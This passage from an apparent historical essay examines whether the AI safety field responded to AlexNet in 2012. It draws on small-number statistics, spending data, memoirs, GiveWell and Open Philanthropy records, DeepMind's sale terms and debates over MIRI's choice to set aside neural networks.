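Someone who took up neural networks because of AlexNet might have had nothing to publish for a year or more, and formal publication could take years longer. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper, was available by 2017, but the *TAI safety bibliographic database* dates it to 2020, when it was formally published.

Grants also take time to spend. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, awarded a round of grants for AI safety research. AI Impacts assumed that the recipients spent none of the money that year, 37% of it in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, partly because grants take months to pass through university offices.

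Suppose AlexNet had prompted a donor to make similar grants in 2013. On the same schedule, the first spending would have come in 2014, when the spending series begins. That spending would then have been part of the baseline, making later growth look smaller.

Paper counts can be slow to reflect researchers' response to a milestone, as mainstream AI after AlexNet suggests. Most entrants to the ImageNet contest had adopted AlexNet's method by the end of 2013. Yet *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that the number of papers in five areas of AI grew steadily and accelerated only after 2015, although growth in citations picked up after 2013. The comparison is rough, because totals for whole areas can hide a rapid change within one of them. But if the rise of deep learning took three years to show up in the number of AI papers, a flat count of safety papers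 in 2013 would be poor evidence that nobody in the safety field had noticed it.

### How large a rise small numbers can reveal

Even perfect records would be hard to interpret because the field was tiny. Suppose an average of four people join a field each year, and six join in the year after a milestone. That 50% rise could easily be chance.

If people join independently of one another and at a constant average rate, the number who join in a year follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ, the probability that exactly *k* people join is

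P(*k*) = λ^*k* e^(−λ) / *k*!

For λ = 4, the probabilities of zero to five people joining add up to 0.785, so six or more would join in about 21% of years, or roughly one year in five, even with no milestone. Eight or more would join in 5.1% of years, and nine or more in 2.1%. By the usual convention, a result is treated as unlikely to be chance if its probability is below 5%, so at least nine people would have to join in a year to meet that threshold.

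Now suppose that the milestone raised the average from four to six. The chance that nine or more people join in the following year is only 15%, so a historian using this test would miss a real rise of 50% about 85% of the time. The historian would miss a doubling to eight 59% of the time. The test would become fairly reliable only if the average tripled to 12, when it would have an 84% chance of detecting the change.

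These figures assume that the historian knows the true average, which is rarely the case. If the only baseline is that eight people joined over the previous two years, the average could have been three or five a year. With that uncertainty included, the probability of nine or more people joining in the next year is 7.5%, and it takes ten for the probability to fall below 5%. People also don't join independently. An institute that wins a grant may hire three people at once, which makes years with many new arrivals more common and pushes the threshold above ten.

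Incomplete records make a rise even harder to detect. If a database includes only half of the people who join, the expected number falls from four to two, and the number needed to show a rise is six, three times the average. The chance of detecting a real 50% rise drops to about 8%.

Critics can still use small numbers to rule out a large response. If only four people joined in the year after the milestone, the average is unlikely to have risen to ten, because four or fewer would then join in only 3% of years. Good records would also show it if the safety field had grown as fast after AlexNet as computer vision did. The ImageNet contest went from an average of seven teams a year to 24 in 2013. On the Poisson assumption, the probability of 24 or more when the average is seven is less than one in a million.

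A critic with a complete list of who joined the field each year could fairly say that there was no rush into it. But "no visible growth" is an overstatement if the critic means that AlexNet led nobody to join. Two extra people in a year would have been a substantial response for a field this small, and no statistical test could have detected them.

### One year, three years or five

Waiting longer helps, because chance matters less as numbers grow. In the same invented example, a milestone that permanently raises the average from four a year to six is easier to detect over several years than over one.

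| Response window after October 2012 | People expected without the milestone | Number needed at the 5% level | Rise this represents | Chance of detecting a lasting 50% rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 4 | 9 | 125% | 15% |
| Three years | 12 | 19 | 58% | 44% |
| Five years | 20 | 29 | 45% | 60% |

Even after five years, the historian would miss the rise four times in ten. The real field also kept changing while the evidence built up.

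A one-year window, which closes in October 2013, leaves almost nothing to examine. The spending series starts later, and McAleese's curve is flat over that year because of how it was made. A historian could truthfully report no visible growth, but these sources would show none even if there had been plenty.

Over a three-year window, the field seems to respond. Spending nearly doubled between 2014 and 2015. AI Impacts attributes most of the increase to MIRI's growth and to industry researchers taking part for the first time.

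After five years the response looks large. Forecast spending for 2017 was six times the 2014 figure, and by 2016 more than 50 organisations had programmes on AI safety, compared with essentially two in 2014. A historian could therefore find either no response or sixfold growth in the same field, depending on the period they choose.

The longer windows also include other events that could explain the growth. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, published *Superintelligence*, in which he argued that machines much more capable than people could escape human control. The book reached readers far outside the field. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together with people worried about AI risk at a conference in Puerto Rico. The open letter based on the article by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark came out of that meeting,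 and the institute's grants followed later that year. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players.

None of these events happened within one year of AlexNet. The book and the conference came within three years, and all of them within five. AI Impacts dates the field's rapid growth from the publication of *Superintelligence* and says that the Future of Life Institute's grants triggered the growth of smaller technical projects in 2016. It doesn't mention AlexNet, but it was explaining where money went, not what first made people worry, so the omission is only mild evidence that AlexNet did little to cause that worry.

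Counting papers over a longer period after a milestone makes it even harder to tell whether the milestone caused any growth. According to *Whose Safety?*, the number of safety papers at AI conferences rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. That rise came after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and few people would call it a response to a contest held more than a decade earlier.

Some of the rival causes were partly results of AlexNet. AlphaGo used deep convolutional networks, and DeepMind might not have built it when it did if such networks had not succeeded in image recognition. Someone who joined the safety field because of AlphaGo is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that the field ignored the rise of deep learning, but not to the claim that it ignored the contest result of October 2012. *Superintelligence* is more clearly a separate cause, since its central argument does not depend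 on neural networks.

A historian can narrow the possibilities by looking at what newcomers worked on. Those who joined because of AlexNet would probably have wanted to study neural networks, while those who joined because of Bostrom could have chosen many topics. The early evidence here favours the critics. AI Impacts describes the research of 2014 as split about evenly between broad strategic questions at Oxford and a technical programme at MIRI that put little emphasis on deep learning. Even if AlexNet had drawn many people into the field by then, it had not yet changed what most of the field's money funded.

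But this test works on the field as a whole and can miss individuals. One researcher might have read the AlexNet paper in 2013, spent a year studying neural networks, and taken a safety job in 2015 after meeting an employer at the Puerto Rico conference. Another might never have thought about AI risk before the conference and taken the same kind of job a month later. Every dataset would record them the same way, and only what they wrote or told others about their reasons could distinguish them.

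## Responses that the counts leave out

No dataset of the AI safety field records a student's choice of graduate programme, a writer's reading habits, a funder's interviews with computer scientists or the clauses in a company's contract. Examples of all four from 2012 to 2015 have since become public. How much these examples help someone defending the field depends on how well documents from the time support them and whether AlexNet influenced them.

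### A student who took up deep learning

The AI researcher David Krueger describes one such response in a memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*. In late 2012, Krueger was giving up on a career in music and had picked out about a dozen online courses while he decided what to study next. He chose Geoffrey Hinton's course on neural networks without knowing who Hinton was. Three years earlier, he had heard a professor give a five-minute talk on deep learning that ended with the conventional view that it didn't work.

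Krueger learned from Hinton's course that AlexNet had won the ImageNet contest, and he saw a demonstration of a network that generated text one character at a time. He had thought that AI with the general abilities of science-fiction machines was probably at least a century away, but now he thought it might take a couple of decades. He writes that in one afternoon he went from not knowing what discipline to pursue to knowing he had to join a deep learning group. He began a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013, with Yoshua Bengio as one of his supervisors.

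Krueger already feared that economic competition would lead people to replace themselves with AI, so the course mainly changed his view of when this might happen. He kept quiet about his worries when he first arrived in Montreal.

AlexNet was only part of what persuaded him. The memoir says the text demonstration impressed him even more, and the course also gave him a theory of why deep learning succeeded where other methods failed. He was also choosing a subject at the time, and the same evidence might not have persuaded someone with a settled career.

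The move to Montreal is easy to verify, but the stated reason for it depends on Krueger's memory. Krueger (2023) agrees with the memoir in an earlier account, *Facing AI extinction*, where he says that before 2012 he didn't expect human-level AI in his lifetime. But he wrote both accounts at least ten years after the event, so their agreement adds little evidence.

The memoir also reprints an email from the time, which Krueger sent to Bengio's research group after the Future of Life Institute published its open letter in January 2015. He wrote that he agreed more with "the alarmists" and called for a "radical refocusing of research" on the risks of AI. The thread ran to 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. This is good evidence that someone in a leading deep learning group was arguing about AI risk by then. Krueger didn't discuss why he had joined the group, so the email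 is not evidence of his reasons.

Krueger writes in his memoir that he found the course "at the beginning of the AI boom", a description he could only have given later and so one of Danto's narrative sentences. He also gave the impression that Stuart Russell started warning about AI in public only after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, but later corrected this because Russell had spoken about it on a conference panel in 2013. An error of a year is minor in a memoir, but it can move a reaction into or out of a one-year response window.

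Krueger believes he was the second person to enter AI research largely out of worry about human extinction. He thought he was the first until he learned that Owain Evans, who had once supervised his internship, had done so a couple of years earlier. A defender can point out that even Krueger hadn't known about a case so close to him. A critic can reply that if his count is roughly right, hardly anybody had entered the field for this reason by 2013. Evans also seems to have entered before AlexNet existed, so concern about AI could bring a person into the field without AlexNet.

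Krueger's case nearly refutes the claim that, by the end of 2015, nobody in the AI safety field had changed jobs, research topics or funding because of AlexNet. It would fully refute the claim only if his private worries in 2012 counted as membership in the field and he would have chosen differently if AlexNet had lost.

### Years of private reading

Gwern, who writes pseudonymous online essays about statistics, genetics and AI, recalls in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* keeping an eye on deep learning "the entire time post-AlexNet". Around 2009, Gwern had read old journals about 1980s AI to improve a Wikipedia article, and had admired the software of the period but not the AI people built with it. Gwern had the opposite impression of deep learning, because the graphics chips were a nightmare to program but the networks did well at perception, where AI had always struggled, and kept improving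 as they grew.

Gwern became convinced only gradually that deep learning might lead to human-level AI, through "years of reading" and occasional striking cases such as AlphaGo. Gwern dates the start of that reading to AlexNet but doesn't describe AlexNet as a turning point.

A person can change their mind without reacting much to any one result. Suppose a reader begins by giving deep learning a 1% chance of leading to human-level AI, and each notable result multiplies the odds by 1.2. The first result raises the probability to only about 1.2%, but after 30 such results it is about 70%. If a historian asked this reader how they responded to AlexNet, the reader would correctly say that they had reacted only slightly.

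The evidence for Gwern's early reading is weak. The account is a draft for a newsletter about 2019, and by then Gwern had come to believe that larger networks would keep getting better. *2019 News* describes the finished newsletter as including "an intellectual autobiography of the past decade" and links to annual summaries that go back only to 2015. Gwern's summary of 2016 already treats AlphaGo as a demonstration of how fast AI could advance, so that part of the story has support from much nearer the time. The part covering 2012 to 2014, the period that matters most for AlexNet, has no such support.

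In the draft, Gwern also asks why "I and everyone else" were wrong to "ignore connectionism", an older name for the neural network approach. The question is about the decades before neural networks began to win contests, though a critic could quote it as a confession. Someone can have ignored neural networks in 2005 and followed them closely from 2012. Whether anyone could have done better in those earlier decades is a separate question.

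### A funder's investigation

The best-documented response came from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007, and from Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that grew out of it. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which Open Philanthropy published in 2016, Karnofsky described how his views had changed.

Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007, and GiveWell was talking to people from the Singularity Institute by February 2011. In a long post in 2012, before that year's ImageNet contest, he explained why he doubted the institute's case. Few experts supported it, and he took this to mean that they had strong counterarguments. His best guess was that the experts expected future AI to be a "tool", which works out an answer and leaves people to act on it, while the institute expected an "agent", which acts to achieve its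 own goals.

In 2013, he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. He began to suspect that their colleagues had no concrete reasons for dismissing the risk and simply weren't interested. GiveWell opened a preliminary investigation in January 2014. According to notes of a conversation with Stuart Russell that February, there had been "limited serious discussion" of the risks among AI researchers (Open Philanthropy, 2014).

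GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) explains that staff then paused the investigation, apart from keeping up with major new material such as *Superintelligence*, when they learned of an upcoming conference on the subject, the Puerto Rico meeting of January 2015. Later that year, Open Philanthropy decided to contribute to the Future of Life Institute's grants. Spending data would show nothing for 2014, although the funder was already interviewing experts then.

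Unlike the other responses, this one can be checked against documents from the time. Berger's June 2014 post, *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, includes a note in which Karnofsky guessed that researchers' inactivity came from neglect rather than justified confidence. Karnofsky's 2016 account quotes the note accurately, so on this point he did not make his earlier view look better in retrospect. Berger, a colleague, ranked AI below biosecurity and research on geoengineering, and was more inclined than Karnofsky to defer to the many experts who weren't worried.

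Deep learning had some influence on Karnofsky, but not much. The section on AI in his June 2014 post mentions neither AlexNet nor deep learning. In 2016, he named the reception of *Superintelligence* as the most dramatic influence on his view of the experts, followed by reports from Puerto Rico. He listed deep learning among several lesser factors. It made him doubt his assumption that people would usually be able to see how an AI system reached its answers. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards, made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016), a shorter version for the public, omits deep learning.

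Participants at a meeting in October 2013 discussed neural networks more directly. MIRI (2014) lists them as Karnofsky, two MIRI staff members, Stanford computer science graduate student Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Amodei asked MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky to imagine that Google had built a vision system about as capable as the human visual cortex, using statistical methods "sort of like the neural network". He asked whether Yudkowsky would be comfortable putting it inside an AI that was meant to be safe. Yudkowsky was basically happy to, provided that people understood the learning algorithm and the system only supplied information and made no decisions.

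The participants edited and paraphrased the transcript, so the wording may not be exact, but MIRI published it within three months. The transcript is good evidence that MIRI's staff were discussing learned vision systems a year after the Florence workshop. It doesn't show whether they had noticed AlexNet by then, because the image network that Google presented in 2012 could just as well have inspired Amodei's question.

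Amodei later changed fields. By 2015, Open Philanthropy listed Amodei as a scientific adviser and a research scientist at the Silicon Valley AI laboratory of Baidu, a Chinese technology company. The move is certain, but these documents don't include a reason for it. Historians are also likely to look up this career because Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. If another biophysicist made the same move for the same reasons but stayed obscure, probably nobody has looked into it.

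### The terms of the DeepMind sale

In January 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as people. A news agency report, *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), mentions price estimates of $400 million to $500 million. Google confirmed the purchase but would not comment further, so the terms were never official.

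Five years later, *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist, reported that the sale had come with safety conditions. According to 9to5Google's summary of the article, the two companies signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" in the year before the sale, and an ethics board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. The source for the agreement was an unnamed person familiar with the transaction. If this person was right, a large company accepted limits on its control of a business it was buying for hundreds of millions of dollars, which is a far more demanding response than a forum comment or a change of reading habits.

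DeepMind's interest in AGI predates AlexNet. JPT's *DeepMind and Google*, which reproduces the opening of the *1843* article, describes Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, speaking in August 2010 about how to build AGI. AlexNet may have mattered more to Google, which had already bought Hinton's company. If the success of neural networks made Google want DeepMind enough to accept unusual conditions, AlexNet helped the founders get a safety agreement, though it wasn't why they wanted one.

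The sale also involved someone from the safety field. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to MIRI, was an early investor in DeepMind and advised the company. Counts of safety staff and spending would leave out his investment because it was in an AI company. But if he invested before October 2012, it was not a response to AlexNet.

For all four responses, the evidence that something happened is better than the evidence of why.

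| Response | Evidence that it happened | Evidence of the cause | Records that could test the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger takes up deep learning, 2012–2013 | Strong | Moderate, from memory | His application to Montreal; emails from that winter |
| Gwern follows deep learning from 2012 | Weak before 2015, moderate afterwards | Weak | Dated bookmarks, saved papers and forum comments |
| GiveWell investigates AI risk from 2014 | Very strong | Strong, and mostly not AlexNet | Internal emails about why the work began that January |
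| DeepMind obtains safety terms by 2014 | Moderate, from an unnamed source | Weak | The agreement, its drafts and the negotiators' notes |

In some of these records, a mention of AlexNet would be more informative than its absence. An application from Krueger that cited the ImageNet result would support his story, but one that left out human extinction would hardly count against it, because he was unsure how researchers would react to the subject.

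### Two memories of AlphaGo

Witnesses can also contradict each other. Years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, several people compared memories online of how MIRI had reacted. One recalled that everyone in MIRI's circle seemed surprised that it had happened in the 2010s rather than a decade or two later. Another, who had been in MIRI's office that week, recalled that the staff saw the win as confirmation because they thought it was just the kind of thing they had been warning about, even though they had not predicted it exactly.

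The second witness asked what observation the first witness's memory of surprise was based on. The first could not remember but offered to search through old writings. Each memory also suited the person who held it. The first witness had argued with MIRI's staff about neural networks and thought the staff were too dismissive of the subject. The second had been part of the scene, and hindsight bias may have affected that witness's memory.

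Both witnesses could be right, because the first was talking about timing and a loose circle of people, and the second about the general course of AI and a few people in one office. A third participant took roughly this view and quoted an essay in which Yudkowsky admitted he had "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains". The bet is better evidence than either memory, because Yudkowsky made it before he knew the result and had a reason to be honest.

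AlexNet is harder to recall accurately than AlphaGo. It happened more than three years earlier and had no televised match to help people remember the date. A historian who asks MIRI's former staff whether AlexNet surprised them should therefore expect confident answers that disagree. To make the answers easier to compare, the historian can ask separately about the result, its timing and what they thought it meant for AGI.

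### Using recollections as evidence

Dated messages should count for more than later memories. Fischhoff reported that people misremembered their own forecasts of President Nixon's trips within months, and memories of AlexNet are now more than a decade old. A message may not be representative, since its owner chooses which ones to publish, but later events can't have changed its wording. Where a memory and a message overlap, as with Karnofsky's note of June 2014, comparing them also helps show how far to trust the rest of the memory.

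Some witnesses take steps to check their own recollections. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel recalls how views among people concerned about AI had shifted over three years, but warns that "this might be an exaggerated memory" and may not be typical, and asks whether others recognise the description. Collecting other people's memories before they had read his would be better still.

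A historian should also look for people who saw the same evidence and did not change their plans, because they seldom write memoirs about it. Suppose that 40 people who worried about AI took Hinton's course and four of them went into machine learning. If only those four tell their stories, the course seems to have converted everyone, although only 10% of those who took it made the move. If two of 40 similar people who never took the course also went into machine learning, the course accounts for only about two of the four. Anyone who credits AlexNet with a career change needs a similar comparison, or at least a reason to think that the person would otherwise have done something else.

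Finally, a defence of the field shouldn't rest only on the possibility of hidden responses. The witness who remembered surprise at MIRI also claimed to have foreseen almost every major advance in deep learning, but had deliberately kept these predictions off the record. That may be true, but nobody can check it, so it shouldn't affect a verdict on the field. A defender who appeals to hidden responses should say who might have responded and what traces they would have left, and then look for them.

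Researchers can estimate how many cases remain hidden by comparing two independent searches, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose interviews identify 12 people who entered machine learning before 2016 because of AI risk, and a search of old emails identifies eight, including six of the same people. The email search found six of the 12 people known from interviews, so it probably found about half of everyone. The total would then be about 16, and the two searches together have found 14 of them. If the lists shared only two names, the estimate would be 12 × 8 / 2 = 48, with 30 people still unknown. The estimate is too low if people who give interviews are also more likely to appear in the email search.

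Even a high estimate would answer only some criticisms. Forty-eight career changes would refute the claim that nobody responded to the rise of deep learning, but not the criticism that MIRI's own researchers knew about neural networks and chose to work on something else.

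## The case that AlexNet's lesson was seen and set aside

Critics who say that MIRI knew about neural networks and chose to work on something else can build much of their case from documents written before AlexNet. Their writers did not know how the ImageNet contest would turn out, so this version of the criticism is much harder to dismiss as hindsight.

### A forecast from before the contest

On Halloween 2009, three years before the contest, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind the following year, spoke to about 50 people in London about superintelligent machines. According to *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009), his last slide described what he expected by the early 2020s. Desktop computers would perform about 10^15 calculations a second. Researchers would have powerful algorithms that explained and replicated deep belief networks, which are neural networks with many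 layers, and would understand fairly well how the brain learns from rewards. Many groups would be building brain-like AGI, and some would get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops. But there would be "no practical theory of Friendly AI", meaning no method for keeping such machines safe however capable they became.

In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He told TIME that he had first made this estimate many years earlier. In the interview, he also called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". On the last day of 2011, he predicted that within eight years there would be a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed. Eight years later, LessWrong readers judged that rudimentary learned versions of each ability existed, but only in separate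 systems. Some of them later thought that Gato, a DeepMind system from 2022, came close to what Legg had described.

Anyone at MIRI could have read the interview, since LessWrong was the field's main forum. After October 2012, they could also have seen the ImageNet result, and Hinton was telling reporters that neural networks would keep improving as they grew.

Legg was right partly for reasons that haven't held up. He relied on the growth of computing power, which did matter, and on discoveries about the brain, which have contributed little to today's leading systems. Critics also remember him because he was right, which is the same kind of selection as choosing milestones by their later fame. Suppose 20 people had made independent bold forecasts, each with a 10% chance of being right by luck. The chance that at least one would be right is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Legg's forecast refutes the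 claim that nobody expected much from deep networks, but one correct forecaster isn't enough to show that others should have agreed.

### What MIRI worked on instead

MIRI was the largest group in the field, so its choices largely determined the focus of technical safety research. According to AI Impacts, it put little emphasis on deep learning in 2014. A critic on LessWrong later wrote that MIRI had bet against neural networks and "lost on that bet just as heavily".

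In about 2021, a MIRI staff member agreed with this description on two points. Before the rise of deep learning, Yudkowsky had expected other methods to reach milestones such as mastering Go. MIRI had also judged that deep learning systems would be too hard to align, or give the goals their designers intend, and had looked for kinds of AI that would be easier to align. It thought this search would probably fail but was worth trying.

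Critics can misremember too, and they sometimes misstate the views of the people they criticise. One critic wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that as late as 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky favoured symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules for a machine to reason with. Another participant pointed to a 2008 blog post in which Yudkowsky said that such systems would never amount to AGI, even on a computer as big as the moon. In January 2026, the critic found the Facebook comments behind the claim and, in an added note, told readers to treat the claim as "unreliable memory".

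In the same 2008 post, Yudkowsky makes fun of enthusiasm for neural networks, which he says people had been marketing as a revolutionary idea for 30 years. Defenders read this as an attack on the marketing. He does praise backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, for working well on many problems. He also says that neural networks' failure to produce "real AI" by then doesn't support any particular conclusion.

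One critic proposed a sensible way to settle what Yudkowsky believed, which is to ask whether he would have been more likely to write each sceptical passage from those years if he expected neural networks to succeed or if he didn't. In another post, Yudkowsky likened an artificial network's resemblance to a brain to a voodoo doll's resemblance to its victim. A sceptic is more likely than a believer to make such remarks, and nobody in the dispute produced a passage from the period in which Yudkowsky predicted that large neural networks would succeed. He has since said in an interview that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, went further than he had thought this kind of system could.

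MIRI's defenders have two main replies. The first is that its mathematics did not depend on how anyone would build AI. Yudkowsky has explained that when a problem is very confusing, researchers can study one obstacle by assuming away all the others. MIRI did this with the problem of an AI that modifies itself. It stated the problem in formal logic to make it precise enough for several people to work on, although its researchers knew that logic represents the real world badly.

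The second reply is that MIRI avoided neural networks because they are opaque. Nobody can easily tell how a trained network reaches its decisions, and MIRI wanted designs that people could understand from the start. This objection predates deep learning's success. In a book chapter published in 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that neural networks are opaque and "cannot easily be rendered unopaque". In the blog post of the same year, he approvingly described a robot controlled by about 20 artificial neurons, whose builders knew what each neuron did.

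The two replies don't fit together well. MIRI wasn't betting on a particular kind of AI if the mathematics applied to any kind, but if it was looking for a safer kind, it was betting that somebody would build that kind before a more dangerous one, or at least that the attempt was worth making. Both replies could be true of different projects, but the first doesn't change the fact that MIRI made the bet the staff member acknowledged. As another critic argued, a safer approach is little help if it never had a chance of working.

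The 2008 chapter also contains what may be the best argument against MIRI. Yudkowsky described a "nightmare scenario" in which powerful AI techniques matured and became public, but nobody could use them to build safe AI without redoing decades of research. Neural networks were one of his examples of an unsuitable technique, so by his own reasoning, AlexNet's sudden success in 2012 was a sign that the nightmare might be starting. A critic can make this argument without citing anything that happened after 2012. It shows that AlexNet bore directly on a danger Yudkowsky had already named, not that he should have foreseen ChatGPT.

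MIRI could answer that such a sign made its search for a safer design more urgent. One critic, who had always thought MIRI very unlikely to succeed, still considered the search a reasonable bet "for at least one team to make", in case the believers in neural networks were wrong. That defence is strongest when other teams are working on other possibilities. But the field's only other large institute, at Oxford, concentrated on broad strategic questions, so if MIRI didn't study the safety of neural networks, almost nobody whose job was AI safety did.

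The journalist Clara Collier raised the issue of symbolic AI versus deep learning in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. She objected that nearly everything about the technology had changed since 2008 but MIRI's conclusions had not. A MIRI employee later called the choice between the two approaches a "non-crucial sidebar", arguing that any sufficiently intelligent system would be hard to make safe. That is a fair point about whether advanced AI is dangerous, since the argument for danger may not depend on the design. But a researcher trying to make a system safe needs to know what kind of system it will be, and AlexNet was evidence about that.

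### Predictions about how people would react

Yudkowsky also predicted how the rest of society would respond to progress in AI. *Will AGI surprise the world?*, a 2014 post by Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, quotes the prediction. Yudkowsky wrote that as AI improved, most people would see no difference between the latest breakthrough and Watson winning on *Jeopardy!* or IBM's Deep Blue beating the world chess champion in 1997. The same people would talk about robot overlords, the same people would insist that humans are special, and the same tiny group would worry about making AI safe.

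Muehlhauser disagreed. He expected policymakers and funders to start responding once prestigious scientists said publicly that advanced AI was plausibly two to six decades away, as they had responded to CFC damage in the late 1970s and global warming in the late 1980s. But he doubted they would coordinate well enough to ensure a good outcome. One commenter thought a fleet of robots acting together would frighten people more than any "smarter talking box". Another expected intellectuals to easily distinguish Watson from AI that was disrupting the economy.

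Fischhoff's students could not set aside an outcome they had read, but a prediction made before an event avoids hindsight bias because nobody knows the outcome yet. The prediction can still be vague or lucky, and people may remember it only because it came true. Its date also matters. Muehlhauser's post came out almost two years after the ImageNet contest, so the prediction it quotes is a better test of reactions to AlphaGo or ChatGPT than of the first reactions to AlexNet.

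In May 2014, Hawking, Russell and two colleagues published a newspaper article that named Watson but not deep learning, which fits Yudkowsky's prediction fairly well.

In October 2017, Yudkowsky argued that there would be no "fire alarm" for AGI. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. A student alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. In Yudkowsky's view, the students with the actors held back because they were afraid of looking foolish, not because they thought a fire unlikely. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but when it rings, everyone knows that everyone else has been warned, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

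Yudkowsky argued that advances in AI are ambiguous signs, like smoke that may or may not mean a fire. Somebody can always say that a task turned out to be easier than people had thought, as many did about chess after Deep Blue. He also warned that history books make past signs look clearer than they were. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky picked these striking cases to make his point, so they don't show how often experts are that wrong.

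Both sides can use this argument. If every sign short of AGI is open to dispute, then AlexNet was too, and being unsure about it was no great failure. But Yudkowsky concluded that people should start work without waiting for a clear sign, and by that standard uncertainty about AlexNet was no reason not to work on neural networks. MIRI had already been working on AI risk in general for years before 2012, so the dispute is about its choice of topic.

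The public's reaction to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, counts against Yudkowsky's fire alarm argument. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* says that many people concerned about AI were unprepared for a moment when people who hadn't been paying attention could feel for themselves how fast the technology was moving. Afterwards it was much easier to ask for strong policies on AI risk. The post concludes that the argument was wrong "in at least one key respect", though right that experts would not reach a clear consensus. A commenter saw an example of "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to underestimate how strongly people react to dangers they can see.

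Yudkowsky was wrong partly because he didn't allow for a system like ChatGPT, which impressed millions of people in conversation but still failed at much that people do easily. He listed an AI that seemed "pretty smart in interaction and conversation" among the things that would persuade leading scientists that AGI was close, and added that such a system would already be AGI.

His prediction may hold better for advances that people only read about, like AlexNet, an entry in a specialist contest, than for a product anyone could try, like ChatGPT. If the public took little notice of AlexNet in 2012, that is roughly what he would have expected. But MIRI's researchers were supposed to be able to tell an important result from a routine announcement.

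### Why people discounted deep learning

Some people recorded why they expected little from deep learning. In 2015, a LessWrong commenter who did not work in AI predicted that it would be "exactly as successful at achieving AGI as all previous latest things" and that in ten years it would be just another chapter in the standard textbook. The commenter said the prediction relied only on the "outside view", which means judging a case by how similar cases have turned out.

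This is reasoning from a base rate, and it deserves some respect. Researchers had greeted earlier methods with similar excitement, and none had produced AGI. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much such a record should count. If something has failed in all *n* attempts so far and nothing else is known about it, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is

1 / (*n* + 2).

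After eight failed fashions in AI, the ninth would have a 10% chance of success. That is low, but "exactly as successful" as its predecessors would mean zero. With so much at stake, a 10% chance that neural networks would lead to AGI would have justified a good deal of work on their safety.

A base rate is also only a starting point. Other commenters answered with evidence about deep learning itself, which had made progress in vision, speech, language and Go, while earlier methods had often worked in just one area. Deep learning could also use far more computing power than older methods. A sceptic in the same discussion replied that other statistical methods are general too, and that replacing logic with statistics had probably been a bigger advance than replacing older statistics with neural networks.

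Suppose, for illustration, that results like these were four times as likely from a method that would lead to AGI as from one that wouldn't. The odds that deep learning would lead to AGI would rise from 1:9 to 4:9, or from 10% to about 31%. Someone who had counted 18 failed fashions instead of eight would go from 5% to about 17%. At either probability, it would still be reasonable to expect deep learning to fall short, but not to treat the question as closed.

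The answer also depends on which past cases seem similar. As one commenter pointed out, every technology goes a very long time without existing and then suddenly exists. Someone who judged flying machines only by their record would have correctly predicted every failure before the Wright brothers, then wrongly predicted that they would fail too. The earlier failures of neural networks were also not independent trials. Researchers had tried them on computers with a tiny fraction of the power available in 2012, so if lack of power had held them back, the old failures were weak evidence of how the new networks would do.

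Others relied on the experts. A supporter of deep learning admitted in the 2015 discussion that its leading researchers were "extremely skeptical of AGI in all forms". That was a fair reason for an outsider to be cautious, but experts' estimates varied by decades with the wording of the question, which made them a weak basis for ruling anything out. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had presented work at two machine learning conferences in 2015. Those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance of it happening within 44 years, while others, asked when machines could fully take over every occupation, gave the same chance within 121 years. The second group had first answered questions about particular occupations, which may explain part of the gap.

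A more technical objection appeared in 2008 in a comment under the name of Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research who had co-written a famous critique of early neural networks. The commenter argued that a network without loops could not tell whether a picture showed one connected object or several, unless it had about as many layers as the picture had points, and that researchers kept quiet about such failures. Critics of neural networks could test this objection, which makes it more useful than a general record of disappointment. But a method with real limits can still transform a field, and AlexNet won its contest without matching everything the human eye can do.

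Some of these reasons were weaker in 2015 than in October 2012, because vision researchers had since adopted AlexNet's method and error rates had fallen by more than half. Someone who gave the same odds on both dates had not learned from the evidence in between.

### Comparing people who knew the same things

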